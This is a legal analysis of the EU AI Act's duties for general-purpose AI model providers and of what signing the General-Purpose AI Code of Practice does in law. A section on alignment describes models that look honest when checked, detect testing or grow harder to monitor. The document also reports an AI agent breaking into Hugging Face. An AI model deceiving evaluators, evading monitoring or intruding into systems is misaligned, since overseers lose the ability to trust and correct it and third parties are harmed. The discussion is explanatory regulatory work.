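# The legal effect of signing the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

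## The duties in the AI Act and the Code written to help meet them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes one way of meeting the duties. One legal question is whether a company that signs the Code and carries out everything in it has broken the law if its model still does serious damage, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers.

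The case is less far-fetched than it was when the Code came out. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described the break-in just before the European Commission gained its power to fine model providers. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its signature alone doesn't show whether it was carrying out the Code's commitments at the time. The difference between signing and adherence matters a good deal in what follows. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had put further questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another signatory.

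### The duties of every provider

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with the changes marked. The regulation's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, does not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, but it replaces a paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice.

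A provider, under Article 3(3), is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Charging for the model makes no difference, and neither does having headquarters in California. Article 53(1) obliges every such provider to do four things:

- (a) write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it to the authorities on request;
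- (b) give the companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining;
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

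Points (a) and (b) do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters (the numbers that training produces) public, unless the model presents systemic risk. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

These four duties have little to do with the damage a model might cause. A company could fulfil all of them and still release a dangerous model.

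### The added duties for models with systemic risk

Safety enters with Article 55(1), which applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Commission's own list of such harms, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) relays it, includes cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, the harmful manipulation of people, dangers to fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model itself. Providers of these models must:

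- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
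- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

This list applies to models with "high impact capabilities" under Article 51. There is no agreed way to measure those capabilities, so the law presumes that a model has them when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication, and the threshold counts all the steps in training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach it in less than twelve days.

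The proxy's one practical merit is that a company can work out the figure before it starts training. Article 52(1) relies on this, since the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. But a count of arithmetic steps is a crude measure of danger, and the Act allows for error in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it may adjust the threshold as technology changes.

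The eight duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1) require a provider to take certain actions, and none of them prohibits harm itself. So the company in the opening example has not broken these provisions merely because the damage occurred. It must still report a serious incident, and failing to do so infringes Article 55(1)(c) however careful it was beforehand. The duty to mitigate risks in Article 55(1)(b) is harder to apply. Because a risk that has turned into damage was not fully mitigated, a lawyer for the Commission could argue that the provider did not mitigate it enough. The provider's lawyer would answer that mitigating a risk means reducing it, and that no method then available would have reduced it further. Most of the dispute over the value of signing the Code concerns this disagreement.

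### Who supervises providers

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. Under Article 3(47), every reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, but providers of general-purpose AI models must also cooperate with those authorities.

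The Office's small staff limits how much of a provider's work it can check independently. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and say the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

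The AI Board and the Scientific Panel advise the Commission. The Board, which has one representative from each member state, may issue opinions on codes of practice and advises on enforcement against model providers. It cannot impose fines, but the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing codes under the amended Article 56(6). The Panel consists of 60 experts, who must be independent of every AI provider. They help develop methods for evaluating models, advise on which models present systemic risk, and can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model. In response, the Commission may designate that model as presenting systemic risk under Article 52(4).

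### How the Code came about and what is in it

The AI Act states the duties briefly, but meeting them takes a lot of work. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", for example, gives an engineer very little guidance. Article 56 therefore tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice to fill in the detail, with a deadline of 2 May 2025.

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Independent experts prepared it with input from many stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite model providers to take part in the drafting, with support from civil society and academics, so the companies under supervision could help write the code by which their own conduct would be assessed. Henna Virkkunen, the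 Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, presented this as an advantage. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that the Code was an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, which is weaker than a presumption of conformity.

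The Code has three chapters, written by separate authors, and twelve commitments. The transparency chapter has one commitment, on documentation, and covers Article 53(1)(a) and (b). It comes with a standard form, and signatories agree to answer requests for information within set deadlines, generally 14 days according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The copyright chapter also has one commitment, to a copyright policy, and its measures include a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. Any provider can use these two chapters.

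The other ten commitments make up the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They run roughly in the order a company would meet them. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework (Commitment 1), identifies its model's systemic risks (2), analyses them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable under the criteria it set in the Framework (4). It then adopts safety mitigations (5) and security mitigations, chiefly against theft of the model (6), and reports on the model to the AI Office (7). It also allocates responsibility for risk within the company (8), reports serious incidents (9), and keeps further records and publishes summaries where necessary (10). Commitment 6 closely matches the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, and Commitment 9 closely matches the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c). Most of the others spell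 out Article 55(1)(a) and (b), where the Act is vaguest.

Each commitment divides into measures that still leave room for argument, so a company that claims to have followed the Code is also claiming to have interpreted it correctly. Commitment 8, for example, has three measures, which require a company to define responsibilities, give the people who hold them adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Under the first, the company must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than fifteen months after the Code, is a report on how to interpret this commitment. It includes a detailed checklist for the first measure because that measure most needed clarification.

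### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the whole Code. By 9 September it listed 21. Eight small signatories, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission included no explanation of the change. The large American signatories all remained, and the September list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, is on it.

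xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stands apart from the 21 because it signed the safety and security chapter alone. The European Commission spells out the consequence: xAI must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". In other words, the company still owes all four duties in Article 53(1) and has to find its own way of proving that it meets them.

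Meta refused outright to sign the Code, announcing its decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after publication, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). It was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The European Commission does list Meta as a signatory of a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but that code concerns Article 50 of the Act and has no bearing on Articles 53 and 55. Those two articles bind providers whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta's refusal does not release it from any duty they impose.

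### The calendar

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

That extra time applies only to the older model. If a company released one model in the EU in June 2025 and another in September 2025, it has until August 2027 to make the first comply, but the duties applied to the second from the day of its release. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the three dates for general-purpose AI models.

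### What alignment is, and why nobody can certify it

Loss of control, one of the systemic risks on the Commission's list, is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. This risk depends in large part on alignment, which means that a model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its outputs score well, and many different inner workings can produce the same good scores. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to look honest when checked may give identical answers in every test. More testing helps only up to a point, because a test covers a finite number of situations and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers can also look inside a model or read the reasoning it writes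 out before it answers, but they cannot yet dependably determine its aims either way. Reading its reasoning may also be becoming less reliable. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Tests can therefore show that a model is misaligned, but a clean result doesn't establish that it is aligned, and there is no certificate of alignment that a provider could obtain, with or without the Code.

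## Demonstrating compliance and being presumed to comply

Under the AI Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies, but if it follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies. Only the presumption shifts the burden of proof, although several published guides to the Code treat the two as equivalent. The burden of proof matters because nobody can certify that a model is aligned, so the Commission and the courts will often have to settle disputes over dangerous models on incomplete evidence.

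### The wording of the Act

The rule on codes appears twice in almost the same words, in Article 53(4) for the duties of every provider and in Article 55(2) for the added duties that come with systemic risk. Both paragraphs, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, consist of three sentences:

- Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published".
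- Compliance with European harmonised standards gives providers "the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standards cover the duties.
- Providers who do not adhere to an approved code, or do not comply with a harmonised standard, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The word "presumption" occurs only in the sentence on standards. Recital 117, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, likewise links the presumption to harmonised standards, while providing that providers should be able to rely on codes to demonstrate compliance (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*).

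The amendments of July 2026 removed any remaining doubt. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The lawmakers gave this as their reason for abolishing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure they no longer thought necessary. The recital also mentions relying on adequate codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)". The second reference is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns authorised representatives.

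The sentence on alternative means is badly drafted. It applies to providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a standard. No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists, so the sentence literally covers every provider, including a signatory that carries out the whole Code. That would make the sentence on codes pointless. Recital 117 points to a more sensible reading, in which alternative means are for providers that have no code or standard available or choose not to rely on one. (Whether the Code still counts as "approved" after the July amendments is a separate problem.) The Act refers to providers who "adhere" to a code, so a company that signs the Code but does nothing to implement it does not benefit from Article 53(4).

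### Harmonised standards and common specifications

A harmonised standard is a technical standard written by one of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40(1), a general-purpose AI model that conforms to such a standard, or to part of one, benefits from the presumption once the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette, has published a reference to it. Other standards do not count. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its aims and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of high-risk AI systems, so the Commission requested a new standard. A model provider could offer an ISO certificate as evidence, but the certificate would not create a presumption.

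Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code until a standard "is published", which could mean either of two events. The standards bodies first publish the standard itself. The Commission then reviews its substance, as the FAQ explains, and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. If reliance on the Code ended when the standards bodies published the standard, signatories would lose the Code's benefit some time before anybody could obtain a presumption, which requires the reference. It makes more sense to read "published" as meaning publication of the reference. This also fits recital 117, under which the presumption arises once the standard is published and the AI Office has found it suitable.

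A similar question is whether a standard that covers only some duties ends reliance on the Code for the others. Article 53(4) does not expressly answer this. The sensible reading is that a standard ends reliance on the Code only for the duties it covers, so a provider could still rely on the Code for its copyright policy after a standard on cybersecurity alone is published.

Article 41 provides a fallback for cases where standard-setting fails. The Commission may then write common specifications, which are technical specifications that it adopts itself by implementing act. It can do so only if it has already requested a harmonised standard and one of four things has gone wrong:

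- none of the standards bodies accepted the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- the standard deals insufficiently with fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal does not yet contain a reference to a standard covering the duties, and that the Commission does not expect one within a reasonable period.

Under Article 41(3), common specifications give the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. The FAQ calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is correct as a contrast with codes but leaves out common specifications. Under Article 41(5), a provider that does not follow common specifications must justify that its own technical solutions meet the duties "to a level at least equivalent". This is a stricter test than the one for a provider that does not follow the Code, which only has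 to show adequate means.

### What a presumption does in a dispute

Under a presumption, once a company proves that its model conforms to the standard, the law infers that the company has met the corresponding duty in the Act. That inference stands until somebody disproves it. According to the European Commission, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity".

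The Commission can challenge a company's reliance on the presumption in two ways. It can dispute that the company followed the standard, which the company has to prove, for example by showing that the company skipped a required test. The presumption then never arises. Or it can accept that the company followed the standard but show that it still failed in its duty, perhaps because the standard's test missed an obvious danger that the company knew about. The second challenge is harder because the Commission itself reviewed the standard before giving it legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament may also object that the standard itself falls short, under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general law on European standards. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard, which would affect every company relying on it.

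A presumption of compliance extends only to the duties that the standard covers. If the standards bodies wrote a harmonised standard on protecting a model's parameters from theft, a provider that followed it could claim a presumption for some or all of the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), but not for the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c). This is because the presumption depends on the Commission having compared the standard with the duty and concluded that a company meeting the standard will also meet the duty. Nobody has made that comparison for duties the standard doesn't address. Each standard with a reference in the Official Journal will have an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act, so that readers can see what the presumption covers.

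### What the Code is evidence of

The Code's first specific objective, as printed in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is to serve as a guide for demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Another objective is to enable the AI Office to assess compliance, which also suggests that adherence alone does not settle the matter.

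The clause on conclusive evidence does not by itself rule out the Code creating a rebuttable presumption of compliance. Conclusive evidence cannot be overturned, and even a harmonised standard does not provide that, since the Commission can rebut the presumption it creates. The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), together with recital 41 of the amending regulation, rules out a presumption based on the Code.

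Popular accounts often overstate the legal effect of following the Code. A copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that EU regulators "will assume" that providers following the Code meet the corresponding requirements. LexisNexis, a publisher of legal information, writes that following codes of practice gives providers a "presumption of conformity" until formal standards are in place. The LexisNexis statement seems to combine two neighbouring sentences of Article 53(4), taking the time limit from the sentence on codes and the presumption from the sentence on standards. If it were right, a new standard would change very little for providers following a code, since they would already have the presumption.

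The law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act. In law, "deeming" something true usually means treating it as true whatever the evidence, so this would give signatories more than a harmonised standard could. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is closer to the Act's text, and says providers can implement the Code's measures to "help demonstrate compliance".

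The inaccurate accounts reflect a real advantage. According to the European Commission, signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, which gives them more legal certainty than other methods of proof. The Commission will probably be easy to satisfy in most cases if a signatory has done everything in the Code. But that is a prediction about the Commission's behaviour, and a company cannot rely on it in court as it could on a presumption.

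### Three companies with the same safety measures

Suppose three companies each release a model that can write and run software. Before release, each spends six weeks testing whether its model can break into computer networks, hires outside testers to try to defeat its safeguards, and blocks the most dangerous methods they find. The testers report another way around the safeguards, which each company leaves open because it judges that few people would discover it. Six months later, criminals discover it and use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

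The Commission suspects all three of breaching Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The first company followed a harmonised standard on risk mitigation, which is imaginary for now. The second adhered to the Code. The third designed its own method and signed nothing. (The first case has to take place some years after the other two, because reliance on the Code ends when a standard covering the duty arrives.)

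| Basis of the company's case | Did it do what it claims to have done? | Is its method good enough in general? | Did it meet the duty with this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The company must show that it conformed to the standard | The reference in the Official Journal settles this, within the standard's scope | The law presumes so, and the Commission must disprove it |
| The Code | The company must show that it adhered to the Code | The Commission's own adequacy assessment supports the company | Open: adherence counts as evidence, and the Commission weighs it with the rest |
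| Its own method | The company must show what it did | The company must persuade the Commission | Open: the company has only its own evidence |

Suppose the standard required outside testing and a written decision on every weakness found, and the company that followed it produces records showing it did both. The Commission then has to show that leaving this particular weakness open was a failure to mitigate, even though the standard allowed it. What happened at the hospital isn't enough to prove that. If experts disagree about how likely anyone was to find the weakness, and the evidence is evenly balanced, the company is treated in law as having met its duty.

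The company relying on the Code also produces its records, including its Safety and Security Framework and its report on the model. The Commission has no presumption to overcome, and adherence to the Code is only one piece of evidence. The Commission may accept that the company carried out every commitment and still conclude from other evidence, such as the testers' warning, that Article 55(1)(b) required the company to close the gap. It would have to explain that conclusion, because it has told companies that they can show compliance by adhering to the Code.

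The company with its own method first has to persuade the Commission that six weeks of testing and a panel of outside testers are an adequate way of mitigating this kind of risk. The Commission wants non-signatories to explain how their measures meet the duties, and the obvious way to do that is to compare the measures with the Code. The comparison would go well here because the company's measures are identical to the signatory's. Once the Commission accepts that the measures are adequate, the company is in roughly the same position as the signatory was at the start.

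So a provider that relies on the Code does not have to argue that its method is suitable. A standard would give the same benefit and would also require the Commission to show that the method failed in the particular case. A provider may be able to rely on the Code for some duties but not others. xAI, for example, can rely on it for Article 55 but not for Article 53.

### Codes under data protection and platform law

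Two of the best-known earlier EU laws that use voluntary codes attach no presumption of compliance to them either. Under Article 40 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), industry associations can write codes of conduct on the handling of personal data and submit them to a data protection authority for approval. Article 24(3) then allows a company to use its adherence to an approved code "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The AI Act is worded a little more generously, because it lets a provider "rely on" a code, while an element is only part of a proof. However, the GDPR provides for accredited bodies that monitor whether companies keep to a code and can suspend or exclude those that don't. The AI Act has no equivalent, and the Commission and its AI Office check adherence themselves.

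Under Article 83(2)(j) of the GDPR, authorities must also consider adherence when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. This would make little sense if adherence amounted to compliance, because a company that had complied would have no infringement to be fined for. Similarly, Article 101(1) of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine, which implies that lawmakers expected some companies with such commitments to infringe the Act.

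The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, is closer in subject matter because it also requires the largest companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 45 of the DSA provides for voluntary codes of conduct. According to recital 104, adhering to a code may count as a suitable way of mitigating risk, but taking part in and implementing one does not in itself create a presumption of compliance. The AI Act had no statement as plain as this until the July 2026 amendments added one.

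The DSA is harsher than the AI Act on companies that refuse to apply a code. Under recital 104 of the DSA, if a platform turns down the Commission's invitation to apply a code and gives no proper explanation, the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act attach no such consequence to refusing the Code, so Meta's refusal to sign is not evidence of a breach.

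### Whether the difference matters in practice

One could object that the distinction between demonstrating compliance and being presumed to comply has no practical effect. Before it can fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission has to find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in Article 48 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights to the Commission's fines in competition cases, and they would presumably do the same here. If so, the Commission bears the burden of proof in a fining case whether or not a harmonised standard exists, and a signatory should get the benefit of the doubt just as a provider that follows a standard would. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, and the Commission will sometimes rebut it, since it can demand documents and test the model itself.

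The objection is right for many duties. The evidence is unlikely to be evenly balanced on whether a company has drawn up its technical documentation. A provider that has filled in the Code's form completely and accurately will have little to worry about, so a presumption would hardly improve its position.

It is weaker for the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The dispute in the hospital case is partly about facts, such as how likely anyone was to find the weakness, but mostly about how much mitigation the law requires. The presumption of innocence helps a company when the facts are in doubt, but it doesn't settle what "mitigate" means. A harmonised standard would partly settle that, because the Commission would have accepted, by giving it legal effect, that a certain level of effort is normally enough. The adequacy assessment of the Code supports a signatory's argument on this point, but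 under the amended Article 56(6) the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, and it need not have decided that everyone who follows the Code has done enough in every case.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) describe compliance as something that providers demonstrate, and Article 53(3) obliges them to cooperate with the Commission. A provider will have to explain what it did and why it thought that was sufficient before any fine, and long before any court argument about the burden of proof. If it had followed a standard, it could cite that standard to explain why its measures were sufficient. A signatory can cite the Code, but the Commission can still ask whether the Code was enough for the model in question.

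How useful a presumption would be depends on how precisely the standard is written. If the standard told companies to take "appropriate" measures, the Commission could dispute whether a company's measures were appropriate, and therefore whether the company had conformed to the standard. The presumption would then be little more useful to the company than the Code. This is a serious problem for alignment in particular. There is no conclusive test for alignment, so a standard could at most prescribe a procedure, such as tests to run and records to keep. A company that followed the procedure would benefit from the presumption even though neither it nor the Commission knew whether the model was aligned.

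The difference between demonstrating compliance and being presumed to comply matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the burden of proof then decides the case. Evidence on alignment is likely to remain inconclusive for some time. In routine supervision, the Code may work almost as well as a harmonised standard, but after a serious loss-of-control incident, a signatory would probably be considerably worse off without the presumption of conformity that such a standard provides.

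### Whether a standard for models is on its way

There is little sign of a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models. *Standard Setting*, by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists six steps in making a harmonised standard, beginning with a formal request from the Commission. The European Commission reports that it has requested standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems rather than models, and the Commission says current work focuses specifically on high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, also says the standards under development will help with the high-risk rules. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models and will test the existing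 Code first.

The Act may not allow the Commission to wait. Article 40(2) requires it to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" covering the requirements for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the duties of model providers. The Commission could argue that "as applicable" lets it decide whether model standards are needed yet. But in Article 40(1) the same phrase only distinguishes the rules for systems from the rules for models, and if it means the same in Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards for both. The July amendments left this duty in place. Osborne Clarke had wondered whether they replaced the whole of Article 40(2), but the official text of the amending regulation only adds a subparagraph on standards for products that fall under several EU laws at once.

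Even a prompt request would not produce a standard quickly. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI in June 2021. By October 2025 the work was so late that they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies adopted EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, five years after they set up the committee. A standard still needs the Commission's review and a reference in the Official Journal before it brings a presumption of conformity. Standards for models might come faster now that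 the committee exists, but their subject is less settled.

The Commission cannot adopt common specifications in place of a harmonised standard yet, because Article 41 allows them only after a request for such a standard has failed. Until the Commission makes that request, providers of general-purpose AI models have no route to a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55.

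## What a signatory undertakes and what the Commission offers in return

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so its value depends on what a company commits to and what the Commission has promised in return. A company can easily make the commitment and later withdraw it. Most of the Commission's promises are loosely worded, and a company would have trouble enforcing them in court. The exception is the promise to give credit for Code commitments when setting a fine, because the Act itself requires the Commission to consider those commitments.

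### The signature and its form

A provider signs by completing a Signatory Form and emailing it to the AI Office. In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) asks that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. There is no deadline, and a company can sign before it has a model on the market. The Commission lists only the signatories that agree to be listed, so an unlisted company may still have signed.

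It is less clear what the signature binds the company to. The Code uses the phrase "Signatories commit to", for example in the commitment on documentation reproduced on cop-reader.pages.dev. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) uses weaker wording, saying that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". In its general questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission says that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have.

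These descriptions are compatible if the signature is a formal statement to a regulator rather than a contract. The company tells the Commission how it intends to meet its duties under the Act, and the executive's signature prevents it from later disowning the statement as a junior employee's mistake. But the company doesn't owe the Commission performance the way a supplier owes a customer goods.

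A provider may also sign some chapters and not others, as xAI did, and it then loses the Code's help only for the duties covered in the chapters it leaves out. The Commission mentions opting out only of chapters, so a provider that dislikes a single commitment apparently has to accept it or give up the whole chapter. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may go beyond its legal duties by signing the safety and security chapter. The Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter's measures will cover.

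### Withdrawing from the Code and signing a new version

A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission mentions no notice period or penalty. Withdrawal does not change the company's duties under Articles 53 and 55, but the company must then prove in some other way that it meets them. If a company withdraws in March, the Commission can still investigate what it did in January, and the company can still cite its adherence in January as evidence. A signatory that expects an investigation therefore has little to gain by leaving.

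The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It will then invite signatories to sign the updated text. A signature therefore covers only the version the company signed, and new commitments require a new signature. The Commission doesn't explain what happens to a signatory that declines the new version. Presumably it remains committed to the old one, but adhering to the old text will be of little use to the company if the Commission no longer considers that text adequate.

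### Reporting to the AI Office

Signatories are supposed to report regularly to the AI Office on how they are implementing their commitments and with what results. Under Article 56(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that participants in a code report. This is only a duty on the Office to try to secure reports, so a signatory that sends none does not infringe Article 56(5), although it may well break a commitment in the Code, such as Commitment 7 on reporting about its model. Article 56(5) also requires, in the copy by the law firm activeMind.legal, that reporting commitments reflect differences in size and capacity, so a start-up can expect to report less than Google does.

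The European Commission (2025) expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Commission states this in its guidelines for model providers, which also contain most of its promises to signatories.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also join a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office announced on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The taskforce is chaired by the AI Office and is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The European Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

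*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026) reports that membership in the Signatory Taskforce is optional and that most signatories have joined. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more on its own initiative or when members ask. It registers the meetings and publishes short summaries that leave out commercially confidential matters. The Commission already had a similar taskforce for its code on disinformation under the Digital Services Act.

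The Taskforce has met more often than its rules require. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about a model's behaviour in real use could supplement the tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Members can comment on guidance and hear early what the Office expects of them. A member that disagrees with the Office about how closely it should monitor a released model can argue its case there before the disagreement becomes an enforcement matter. Werner describes no power for the Taskforce to settle such a disagreement. Companies outside the Taskforce can still take part in the Office's public consultations.

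### Breaking the Code without breaking the Act

The Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. Under Article 101(1), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
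- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Code is not a provision of the Act, and nothing in Article 56 obliges a signatory to keep its commitments. If a signatory met every duty in Article 55 but did nothing to promote a healthy risk culture, as it committed to do under Commitment 8, the Commission could complain but could not fine the company. Under Article 93(3), the Commission may adopt a decision making a provider's offer to mitigate a particular systemic risk binding, but the Act has no equivalent for promises in a code.

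In practice, a breach of the Code will often indicate a breach of the Act. A signatory that hides a serious incident breaks Commitment 9 and almost certainly Article 55(1)(c) too. Where the Act is vaguer, a signatory that ignores a commitment loses its main evidence of compliance and has to find other evidence. It will also struggle to deny negligence. If it promised in writing to arrange outside testing, for example, it can hardly claim not to have known that such testing was expected. And if it falsely claims to have carried out a commitment when answering a request under Article 91, it can be fined for that answer alone.

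The Commission does not have to rely on the company's own account to discover this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with model providers can report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build on the models. Both are for breaches of the Act, so an employee who knows that a signatory is ignoring the Code would do well to explain which legal duty it is failing to meet. (A company that advertises its signature and then ignores the Code may also have a problem under consumer law.)

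### Closer attention to adherence, more trust and less paperwork

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out eight days after the Code. In paragraph 94, the Commission promises that for providers who adhere to an adequate code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". The AI Office would therefore first ask whether a signatory has written the Safety and Security Framework it promised and is following it, rather than start by asking whether such a framework is a sensible way to manage risk.

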